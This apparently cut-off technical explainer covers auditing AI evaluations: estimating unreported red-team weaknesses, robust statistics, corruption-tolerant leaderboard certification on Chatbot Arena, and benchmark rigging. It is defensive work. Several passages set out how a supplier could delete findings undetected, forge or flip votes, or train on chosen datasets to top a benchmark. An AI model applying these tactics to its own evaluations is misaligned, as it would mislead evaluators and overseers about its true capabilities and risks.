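Neither regrading nor replaying can find a deleted success, so the evaluator needs findings from an independent team. Suppose team A finds 40 weaknesses in a model and team B finds 50, with 20 in common. Team B found half of team A's weaknesses. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there must be about 100 in total:

N = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together the teams have seen 70 attacks (40 + 50 − 20), so about 30 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wildlife. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes its use in software security, where one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether another team finds them. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. A version that corrects for small samples gives a total of 99, with a 95% interval of about 76 to 121.

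The calculation assumes that the two teams find weaknesses independently. If team B is c times as likely to find a weakness that team A found as it is to find weaknesses in general, the estimate will be about N/c. Teams that use the same public lists of attacks might have a c of 1.5, which would raise their overlap to 30 and lower the estimate to 67. If the teams split the work, with one testing chemistry and the other cyberattacks, the overlap might fall to 10, which would double the estimate to 200.

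Teams that never communicate can still produce dependent results, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others. For example, a system might have 50 easy weaknesses and 50 hard ones. Team A finds 35 easy and 5 hard, while team B finds 40 easy and 10 hard. If the teams search independently within each group, they should have about 28 easy weaknesses and 1 hard one in common. The estimated total is then 40 × 50 / 29, or about 69. Since the teams have found 61 between them, this suggests that only about 8 are missing, when 39 actually are.

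Such dependence is probably common. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain, so the expert's attacks mostly worked better against the same weak points. An evaluator should usually treat the capture–recapture figure as a lower estimate, unless the teams deliberately divided the work. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) mentions a related method from ecology, Chao's lower bound, which allows for some species being harder to find than others. For the two teams with 20 weaknesses in common, this method gives an estimate of about 101, close to the simple estimate.

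The result also depends on which weaknesses count as the same. If the evaluator treats two wordings of one trick as different weaknesses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate grows. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Whoever matches the findings should apply this rule without knowing how the matches affect the supplier.

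When the supplier is team A, the evaluator can count how many of team B's findings appear in the supplier's file. Suppose the supplier found 40 weaknesses and deleted 20 at random. Its file would contain only about 10 of team B's 50, but the estimated total would still be 20 × 50 / 10, or 100. If the supplier's past files contained half of what an independent team found, the probability of finding 10 or fewer of team B's 50 in this one is about one in 84,000. The supplier may have searched less carefully this time, so the evaluator should ask for the testing logs before concluding that somebody deleted records.

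Selective deletion is much harder to detect. If the supplier deletes only the 20 weaknesses that team B didn't find, the estimate becomes 20 × 50 / 20, or 50, and team B appears to have found everything. To prevent this, the evaluator should collect the supplier's file before the supplier can learn what team B found.

Another statistical approach, the Good–Turing method, estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. With 12 such kinds in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues developed a related upper limit that a developer can check after every test without losing its statistical guarantee. Their basic method assumes that each test is an independent draw from a fixed set of tasks, which isn't true when a red-teamer builds on earlier attacks. They extend it to some cases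 where the mix of tasks differs from real use. In this example, a supplier could reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero by deleting the 12 records of failures seen once, so the method is safe only if the evaluator has the complete test log.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* also describes planting flaws to measure how many the testers find. For AI systems, an evaluator could give the supplier's red team a test model with 20 known weaknesses and count how many appear in the team's report. If 12 do, the reporting rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. The team may have failed to find the other 8 or deliberately left them out, and the rate may not apply to real weaknesses if the planted ones are unusually easy to find. The supplier must not know which model contains the planted weaknesses, or it could report fully on that model and omit successful attacks on the others.

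## How many corrupted records can change a result

Regrading and replaying miss some corrupted records, so an evaluator also needs to know how much those records could change the result. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when part of the data is false, offers ways to work this out.

### Huber's model and the breakdown point

In the 1960s, the statistician Peter Huber described corrupted data as a mixture:

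P = (1 − ε)X + εN

X is the honest distribution, N is any distribution the adversary chooses, and ε is the corruption fraction. The adversary in this model is oblivious and can only add records. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, mostly assume a stronger adversary, who inspects the honest records and then replaces up to a share ε of them. (Huber also built hypothesis tests that tolerate some false records.)

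The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted records that can push it arbitrarily far from the value it would have without them. Suppose a model takes an average of 30 seconds on each of 1,000 tasks, and somebody changes one record to 100,000 seconds. The average rises to about 130 seconds, and a larger false value would raise it further, so the mean breaks down with a single record. The median barely moves, because it depends only on the middle of the sorted times, and its breakdown point is one half. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 5% before averaging breaks down at about 5%.

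For normally distributed data, altering 2% of the records can move the median by at most about 0.05 standard deviations. Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit if 2% of the records are still corrupted. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that every other estimate has the same problem, because two different honest distributions, each mixed with the right false records, can produce exactly the same data.

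### Right-or-wrong scores

Medians and trimmed means are of little use when every record is 0 or 1. The median of a model's graded answers is 1 whether it gets 51% or 95% of them right. Trimming fails because a forged pass looks the same as a real one. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 items, and someone changes 20 failures to passes. The untrimmed score rises from 70% to 72%. Discarding the top and bottom 5% removes 50 passes and 50 failures from each version of the file, so the trimmed score rises from 72.2% to 74.4%, slightly more than the 2-point rise without trimming.

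The ordinary average already has some protection, because one altered record out of n can't move it by more than 1/n. If a file shows s successes in n records and somebody may have altered k of them, the honest score lies between

(s − k)/n and (s + k)/n

If up to 20 results in a 1,000-item evaluation were altered and the reported score is 72%, the original score could have been anywhere from 70% to 74%. The range is different if the 20 records were instead forged or removed.

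| Possible manipulation | Honest score, if the file shows 720 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 results altered | 70.0% to 74.0% |
| 20 of the 1,000 results forged | 71.4% to 73.5% |
| 20 further results removed | 70.6% to 72.5% |

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from corruption. Without corruption, the 95% confidence interval for 720 successes in 1,000 results is about 69% to 75%. Allowing for 20 altered results widens it to about 67% to 77%. With 100,000 results and the same fraction altered, sampling error would nearly disappear, but corruption would still leave a range of about 70% to 74%.

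The same bound can make a low attack success rate almost meaningless. If a red-team file shows 42 successes in 1,000 attacks and the supplier could have relabelled 40 records, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 8.2%.

An evaluator can sometimes get k from access records, for example by counting the results that one contractor graded alone. Otherwise, it is easier to start from the claim and work out how many alterations it can withstand, which is called its corruption tolerance. A claim that the model scores at least 70% has a tolerance of 20 because it still holds after any 20 alterations but can fail after 21. Khosravi and Huo show how to recompute the tolerance as votes arrive.

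The median becomes useful again if only a few sources are corrupted. Suppose 25 graders each judge 40 randomly assigned answers, with an average success rate of 72%. One dishonest grader who marks all 40 as failures lowers the overall score by about 2.9 percentage points, but the median of the 25 graders' success rates would move by less than one point on average. The median has a somewhat larger sampling error, and it would fail if more than half of the graders colluded.

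### Altered answer keys

A changed answer key affects every model tested on the item, so it can shift a comparison more than a changed result can. Suppose model A passes 740 of 1,000 multiple-choice items and model B passes 720. If somebody changes the key to B's answer on an item that A got right and B got wrong, A loses a point and B gains one, which narrows the gap from 20 items to 18.

Ten such changes produce a tie, and 11 put B ahead by two. An adversary who can see both models' answers can always find enough items to change, because a 20-item lead means A passed at least 20 items that B failed. Changing A's graded results, or deleting items that only A passed, moves the gap by one item at a time, so either method would need 21 changes to reverse the lead.

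An adversary who can't see the models' answers has far less effect. Changing 11 keys at random would mostly alter items that both models passed, and both would then fail them. If wrong answers are spread evenly over four options, the gap between their scores would shrink by only about 0.3 items on average.

The bound therefore describes the worst case, which honest errors rarely approach, as the FrontierMath corrections suggest.

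### Spectral filtering

Robust methods help more with data that has many dimensions, such as embedded prompts, because corrupted vectors can be impossible to recognise one at a time. Suppose 10,000 embeddings with 400 dimensions are rescaled so that uncorrupted points vary around zero with a variance of 1 in every direction. A typical uncorrupted point is then √400, or 20, units from the centre. If an adversary replaces 2% of the points with ones that are also 20 units away, but all in the same direction, none of them is unusually far out, yet together they shift the mean by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4, units.

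Taking the median of each dimension separately doesn't solve the problem, because the small errors in the dimensions add up. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the total error can grow in proportion to ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

The solution relies on a side effect that the adversary can't avoid. If a share ε of corrupted points shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε from the true mean in that direction on average. They therefore add at least

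ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example, this is 0.4²/0.02, or 8, when the honest variance is 1. With 10,000 honest points in 400 dimensions, chance would raise the largest variance to only about 1.4, so the corruption is easy to detect. A shift of 0.05 would add just 0.125, which chance could hide, but the mean would then be nearly right anyway.

The filtering algorithm turns this into a procedure:

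1. Compute the mean of all the points and their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of dimensions varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the points vary most. This is the matrix's top eigenvector, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue.
3. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction, and remove some of the most distant ones.
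5. Go back to the first step with the remaining points.

The fourth step will always remove some honest points too. In the basic version, the threshold ensures that at least two-thirds of the removed points are corrupted. A randomised version removes points only from the share ε furthest out, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance. Across repeated runs, it removes at least as many corrupted points as honest ones on average. Neither version is designed to remove every corrupted point. Those scattered in random directions may remain, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

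If the honest data has thin tails and a known covariance, the remaining error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), however many dimensions there are. If the evaluator knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is proportional to √ε. When 2% of the records are corrupted (ε = 0.02), ε√log(1/ε) is about 0.04 and √ε is about 0.14.

Embedded prompts don't automatically meet these conditions. A few topics and languages account for much of their spread, so their variance differs greatly between directions. The evaluator would need to estimate the covariance of the uncorrupted prompts from a trusted sample and use it to rescale the data, which takes more trusted prompts than the embedding has dimensions.

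The guarantees also require a lot of data. According to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), estimating the mean takes roughly d/ε² records when the covariance is known, and estimating the covariance takes roughly d²/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, 400 dimensions and ε = 2% would require a million prompts for the mean and 400 million for the covariance. Reducing the embeddings to 20 dimensions lowers these figures to 50,000 and one million, but it may discard the adversary's direction. The weaker √ε guarantee needs only about d/ε records, or 20,000 prompts in 400 dimensions.

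Filtering is therefore best suited to a large file that somebody may have padded with similar prompts, since these would pull the mean in one direction. It can't find a relabelled attack, because changing the label doesn't change the prompt's embedding. It would also flag a small group of honest Thai prompts in a mostly English file, so a person should read the removed prompts before discarding them.

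### Removing the most influential votes

Leaderboard scores come from many votes fitted together, so no simple count gives the number of votes that would change the winner. Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick use a shortcut. They give every vote a weight of 1 and calculate how quickly the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores would change as each weight changed. If ψₙ is that rate for vote n, then

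gap after deleting a set of votes ≈ original gap − Σ ψₙ

where the sum runs over the deleted votes. The method deletes the votes with the largest ψₙ, refits all the scores exactly, and checks whether the order has changed. To test a whole top five, it compares the models inside it with those outside, starting with the closest pair. A check on about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a laptop.

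Unexpected results have the most influence. Other things being equal, a model's loss in a contest it had a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss to an evenly matched opponent.

The table shows how many deletions were enough to change first place.

| Dataset | Who judged | Deletions needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
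| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.2% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Every successful deletion in the table is certain because the refit confirmed it. The true minimum may be lower, however, because the shortcut can miss a group of votes that matter a great deal together even though none looks important alone.

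One of two closely ranked versions of GPT-4 lost both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes. Visitors preferred a small open model's advice on Python packages and a 45th-ranked model's suggestions for C++ projects. Huang and colleagues showed the replies to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's much better in both cases. Two votes are too few to tell whether they were careless, dishonest or just unusual.

Much of the fragility comes from the narrow gap between the top models. Changing the first-placed model took 38 deletions when the second-placed model's contests were excluded, and 63 when those of the second- to fifth-placed models were excluded. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions, but a wider gap between its six models might also contribute.

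Deleting a few votes can also change a ranking that accounts for confidence intervals. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and deleting 29 votes, or 0.05%, was enough to change which models shared first place. The intervals describe how scores vary when the votes are a random sample, but an adversary would choose which votes to delete.

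Deleting votes at random does far less damage than deleting chosen ones. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. A storage fault that lost votes at random would therefore probably not change the winner on most of these leaderboards, but an insider with permission to delete votes could easily change it.

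### Targeting whole datasets

Many benchmarks combine scores from dozens of smaller datasets, and a developer can try to win by training a model on some of them, which is deliberate test-set leakage. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining votes. It treats each dataset as a voter who ranks the models. Training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to move one candidate up while keeping the others in the same order, a problem known as shift bribery.

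If a model gets a perfect score on every dataset a developer targets, the number of datasets needed to put that model first depends on how the benchmark combines the scores.

When models are ranked by arithmetic mean, a developer can overtake the leader by manipulating the fewest datasets if it picks those on which its model has the most to gain. Suppose the model averages 70% on 24 datasets and the leader averages 75%, a total deficit of 120 percentage points. If the model's three lowest scores are 40%, 50% and 60%, perfect scores on those datasets would add 60, 50 and 40 points. The first two add only 110 points, so the developer needs all three.

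With a median, the model must match the best rival's median on about half of the datasets. With pairwise majority, it must match or beat each rival on at least half of them.

Mean win rate, the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, limits how much one perfect score can help. If a model matches or beats half of a large field on every dataset, a perfect score adds at most 50 points on that dataset. If the leader's mean win rate is 97%, the model trails by 24 × 47, or 1,128 points, over 24 datasets, and its developer needs perfect scores on 23 datasets to close the gap.

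Gordienko and colleagues applied each rule to two benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, with results for 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. They treated each model in turn as the one to promote. The table gives the median number of datasets needed to promote a model.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
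| Median | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Mean win rate looks much safer than the arithmetic mean for the middling models these medians describe, but few developers would expect to push such models to first place. Its advantage is smaller for models already near the top, which are the most likely to benefit from manipulation. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could put 1% of models first under the arithmetic mean, 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority.

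Mean win rate has its own weakness, since it depends on which models are compared. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a developer can raise a model's mean win rate by entering many slightly weaker versions of it. HELM used a mean score for a new benchmark in 2025, partly because of this dependence on the set of models.

Finding the smallest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard optimisation software.

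The assumption of perfect scores favours the developer. Llama-2, for example, still failed more than half of the MMLU-Pro items after one pass of training on them. Real developers might therefore need more datasets than the table suggests, although longer training could narrow the difference.

### Fragile results without manipulation

Even if a few records could overturn a result, the data may not have been manipulated. Huang and colleagues also ranked professional basketball teams from 109,892 games and found that deleting 17 games, or 0.016%, changed which team ranked first. That is a smaller share than on most of the AI leaderboards, probably because the best teams were closely matched.

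The method behind these figures comes from economics. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found that a single household among about 16,500 determined whether a study of small loans in Mexico showed a rise or a fall in average profit. Other results they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. They attribute the difference to the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual records. A result can be fragile even when the data has no extreme values and the statistical model is correct.

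A large sample doesn't prevent a small share of corrupted records from changing a result. In normally distributed data, deleting the highest 1% of records lowers the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. Suppose the true mean is 0.02 standard deviations above zero. With a million records, the sample mean would be about 20 standard errors above zero, which chance could hardly explain, but deleting the highest 1% would still make the mean negative.

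Broderick and colleagues recommend more care in applying fragile results to slightly different populations, but they don't recommend discarding them. Evaluators can use the list of influential records mainly to decide which ones to inspect first. Suspicion should depend on what the inspection finds, such as several decisive votes from one account or changes to the stored file after the vote.

A result can withstand the deletion of hundreds of records and still be false. If someone forges enough votes to give a model a large lead, overturning that lead will also require deleting many votes.

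## Certifying a leaderboard while votes arrive

The counts in the previous section apply to a finished file, but votes on a public leaderboard keep arriving, and anyone can read the standings at any time, including an attacker deciding when to act. A claim such as "model A leads model B" therefore needs a guarantee that holds whenever someone reads it.

### Why repeated looks produce false claims

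A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the operator computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the operator checks after every 100 votes whether the interval for A's win rate excludes 50%. The chance of at least one false lead rises from 5% at the first check to about 14% after five checks, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. If votes kept arriving forever, a false lead would eventually be certain to appear. An attacker can make a false lead more likely by waiting until the interval almost excludes 50% and then adding a few votes.

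*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), another paper by Khosravi and Huo, points out that the usual confidence intervals for leaderboard ranks are valid for only one look at the data. A method is anytime-valid if the probability that it makes even one false claim across all looks is at most a chosen error level α.

### Testing by betting

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on A in every contest between A and B. The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B, so that at each honest vote A is at most as likely to win as to lose. Let W be 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and ½ for a tie. Each vote multiplies the gambler's wealth by

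1 + λ(W − ½)

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a win adds 10% to the wealth, a loss removes 10%, and a tie changes nothing. If the models are evenly matched, the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1, so the wealth can't grow on average. If A wins 60% of the votes, the wealth grows by about 1.5% per vote and compounds.

Large wealth is therefore evidence that A is better. If the wealth can't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, which happens with probability p. The average final wealth is then at least 20p. It can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so p is at most 1/20.

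The inequality comes from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, according to *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Ville called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning a casino's entire capital. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) applies the inequality to the two-sample problem, so an evaluator who receives a supplier's data in instalments could compare it with a trusted sample as each instalment arrives.

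Betting tests let an operator check the results at any time, but *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that they often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. An operator who plans to look only once would do better with an ordinary test.

### From wealth to corruption tolerance

Ville's inequality assumes the votes are genuine. With λ = 0.2, 32 forged wins in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to about 21 and produce a false claim. Khosravi and Huo solve this by calculating how much wealth a corrupted vote can add and subtracting it.

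This is possible only if the bet has a cap. At λ = 2, the gambler would stake everything on each vote, and one honest loss would reduce the wealth to zero. An attacker who changed that loss to a win would increase the wealth by an infinite factor. If λ stays below 2, each corrupted vote has a limited effect. A forged win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2. Changing a loss to a win replaces the multiplier 1 − λ/2 with 1 + λ/2. In natural logarithms, the costs of the two kinds of corruption are

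forged vote: c = ln(1 + λ/2)

altered vote: c = ln((1 + λ/2)/(1 − λ/2))

If K is the wealth so far, the corruption tolerance is

B = ln(αK)/c, rounded down

The numerator is the gambler's evidence beyond the threshold of 1/α, and dividing it by c gives the number of corrupted votes that could have supplied that excess. If the wealth is below the threshold, the operator makes no claim. Otherwise, the operator publicly claims that A is better than B unless more than that number of votes were corrupted. The probability that any such claim is ever false is at most α, even if the attacker watches every published tolerance and has no limit on the number of votes.

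Suppose A has won 1,800 of 3,000 votes against B, with no ties, and the operator uses λ = 0.2 and α = 0.05. The logarithm of the wealth is

1,800 × ln 1.1 + 1,200 × ln 0.9 = 171.56 − 126.43 = 45.13

Subtracting ln 20, or 3.00, leaves a margin of 42.13. Each forged vote reduces the margin by ln 1.1, or 0.0953, so the claim withstands 442 forged votes. Each altered vote reduces the margin by ln(1.1/0.9), or 0.2007, so the claim withstands 209 altered votes.

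The tolerance would be higher for a claim about only the honest votes in the finished file. A has 600 more wins than losses there, so the honest votes favour A unless an attacker forged at least 600 votes or altered at least 300. The tolerance is lower because it supports a claim about how voters choose between the models, and because it allows for checking the results continuously as votes arrive.

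An attacker can make an even match look like a 60% win rate by forging 20% of the votes (20 forged wins plus 40 wins from 80 honest votes gives 60 wins in 100) or by changing 10% of the votes from losses to wins. Khosravi and Huo prove that, when there are no ties and voters' preferences are stable, no valid method's tolerance can keep exceeding these shares, and that their own method's tolerance comes close to them as votes accumulate.

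### Why altered votes cost more

If the attacker sees votes before changing them, treating corrupted votes as forged rather than altered can make the tolerance too high. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the attacker turns A's first 40 losses into wins. About 40 honest wins arrive in the meantime, so the leaderboard shows 80 wins in 80 votes. The logarithm of the wealth is 7.62, or 4.63 after subtracting ln 20. Treating corrupted votes as forged gives a tolerance of 48. The operator would then claim that A is better unless more than 48 votes were corrupted, which is false because A and B are equally good and only 40 votes were corrupted. Treating them as altered gives a tolerance of 23, and the claim is true because more than 23 votes were corrupted.

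This attacker does more damage because they change only losses. Knowing future votes as well would not help them further if λ stays constant, because the most damaging strategy is still to flip the first losses. The smaller penalty is enough against an attacker who overwrites votes without seeing them.

Khosravi and Huo ran 10,000 simulations, each with 5,000 votes between equally strong models. With 20 flipped losses and a bet of 0.2, the smaller penalty led to a false claim in 37% of runs. The larger penalty kept that rate at or below 5% for every number of flips they tried.

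Which cost to use therefore depends on who might interfere. Outsiders with fake accounts can only forge votes, while staff or contractors with access to stored votes can alter them. The higher cost covers both cases.

### Why limits on corruption per vote miss bursts

Earlier anytime-valid methods that tolerate corruption assume that the chance of corruption at each vote stays below a fixed limit, such as 2%. An attacker who adds 100 forged votes to 5,000 honest ones corrupts about 2% of the total. But if all 100 arrive in one burst, every vote in that burst is forged, which violates the assumption.

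Raising the per-vote limit doesn't help. Under the null hypothesis, A has at most an even chance of winning, but a forged vote makes a win certain, so the limit would have to be at least 50%. An attacker could then make an even match produce any sequence of wins and losses, so a valid test could almost never conclude that A is better.

In the same simulations, a test with a per-vote limit produced a false claim in about 26% of runs when 20 forged wins arrived together and in every run when 40 did. When the forged votes were spread out at random, its error rate stayed below 5%.

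### Choosing the bet

The bet size affects how soon the operator can make a claim and how much corruption the claim withstands. The table assumes a steady 60% win rate and the same error level as before.

| Bet (λ) | Votes before the first claim | Forged votes withstood after 3,000 | Altered votes withstood after 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 239 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 442 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 340 | 477 | 232 |
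| 0.02 | 1,540 | 286 | 142 |

Large bets build wealth quickly, but they also increase the effect of each corrupted vote. Small bets take longer to give any tolerance but eventually give the largest ones. The guarantee fails if the operator picks the bet after seeing the votes.

Khosravi and Huo avoid choosing a single bet by running 14 gamblers at once, with bets from 1 down to 0.011. For each possible number of corrupted votes b, they subtract b times each gambler's cost per corrupted vote from the logarithm of that gambler's wealth, then average the reduced wealths. The tolerance is the largest b for which this average is at least 1/α. In the worked example, the tolerance is about 445 forged votes, slightly more than the single bet of 0.2 gives, and the method doesn't require a guess at the win rate.

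### The replay on Chatbot Arena votes

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on Arena's public file of 1.8 million votes between 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. In each of three closely matched pairs, a simulated attacker promoted the slightly worse model. Each replay resampled the pair's votes with replacement and added the corruption. The table shows how often each method made a false claim, averaged over 1,000 replays of each pair.

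| Method | No attack | 100 forged in a burst | 400 forged in a burst | 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 95% interval, updated every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Betting with no allowance for corruption | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Per-vote limit | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| Tolerance at the forged cost | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Tolerance at the altered cost | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

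Checking the results repeatedly explains only a small part of why the standard interval failed. Each pair had about 6,000 votes, and 400 forged wins would raise the worse model's average result from about 49% to 52%. With that many votes, 52% is more than four standard errors above an even match, so a single check at the end would also have produced a false claim.

For the new method's 1% figure, Khosravi and Huo count a claim as false only if its tolerance is at least as large as the number of votes the attacker corrupted. The new method gives a tolerance of zero or more exactly when betting with no allowance makes a claim, so with 400 forged votes it also put the worse model ahead at some point in about 99% of replays. Nearly all of those claims were still true because their tolerances were below 400. A leaderboard that showed the order without the tolerance would mislead readers almost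 as often as the standard interval.

On the real votes, the tolerance varied widely between pairs.

| Leader and opponent | Votes | Forged votes withstood | Altered votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B | 14,858 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B | 11,971 | 1,053 | 517 |
| Llama-3-70B, Reka Core | 8,446 | 80 | 39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | No claim | No claim |

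How many forged votes a result can withstand depends more on the margin than on the number of votes. Llama-3-70B averaged 51.8% against Reka Core, counting ties as half a win, and even with 8,446 votes the result could withstand only 80 forged ones. For most of these pairs, the tolerance was 90–97% of what a standard interval computed once at the end would allow, so anytime validity lowered it by only a few percent when the margin was clear.

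An attacker can also forge votes against a true claim. Each forged loss for the leader lowers the forged-vote tolerance by about one, so removing the claim that Llama-3-70B is better than Llama-3-8B would take 1,986 forged losses. A burst of 800 halfway through the data never pushed that claim's tolerance below zero.

### Claiming a whole leaderboard at once

These tolerances apply to one pair at a time. With 129 models there are 16,512 ordered pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the threshold from 20 to 20 × 16,512, which subtracts another 9.7 from the logarithm of the wealth. In the worked example, the tolerance would fall from 442 forged votes to 340. Khosravi and Huo use a less strict correction called closed testing, but on the Arena data it raised the tolerance by at most one vote.

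Votes from the last 120 days alone were enough to certify 613 of the 16,512 orderings. Most pairs of models had no votes in that period. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 53 forged votes when it was the only claim being certified, but it could not be certified alongside all the others.

The method also works on benchmarks. Each item counts as a vote between two models, with a tie if both pass or both fail. Khosravi and Huo compared 11 to 15 models on each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions), Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) and SWE-bench Verified. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify the order of the top two models on any benchmark. Among the top five models, the strongest claim was that o3 was better than GPT-5 on Omni-MATH, and it withstood only seven altered items.

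These benchmarks are too small to separate models with similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the first- and sixth-placed models scored 76.8% and 72.8%, a gap of 20 tasks out of 500. Suppose 40 tasks were solved only by the higher-scoring model and 20 only by the other. The average wealth of the 14 gamblers would be about 7, short of the 20 needed for a claim, even with no corruption and only one pair being compared. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, clearly separated pairs of small open models withstood between 714 and 1,102 altered items.

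### Publishing the best of many private variants

A developer can obtain a false lead without forging anything, by testing many variants and publishing the one with the luckiest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March.

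*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study with several authors from the AI company Cohere, also describes submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the best of several noisy scores produces an inflated score. The margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average at that stage of voting.

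It is unclear how much developers gained in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Part of any gain may be legitimate, because variants can differ in quality and testing helps a developer find the best one.

To correct for luck, Khosravi and Huo multiply the threshold by the number of variants, V. With 27 variants, the wealth must reach 540 instead of 20. This follows from a small extension of Ville's inequality, in which each variant has its own gambler who starts with one unit. If no variant is better than the opponent, the average wealth of the 27 gamblers can't grow in expectation, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. A single gambler with 540 would bring the average to at least 20 even if the other 26 had nothing. The guarantee therefore holds however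 the developer chooses which variant to publish.

The correction subtracts ln V from the logarithm of the wealth, where V is the number of variants. For 27 variants and a bet of 0.2, this reduces the tolerance by about 35 forged votes, so the 442 in the worked example would fall to 407. In simulations where no variant was better than the opponent, publishing the best of 27 led to a false claim 52% of the time without the correction and 2.5% with it.

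The operator must fix the maximum number of variants in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time for each provider, and permanently publishing every score. LMArena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Arena (2026) now requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they will release, and it removes the score if the model isn't public within two weeks. These rules prevent a developer from publishing one model's score and releasing another, but they don't correct for choosing the luckiest variant.

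Private testing can also let a developer collect more Arena prompts to train on, an advantage that no threshold corrects. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing three variants instead of one raised Cohere's share of Arena prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model trained this way may really win more Arena votes, and the certificate would then correctly confirm its lead even if the model is no better at anything else.

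### Assumptions and limits

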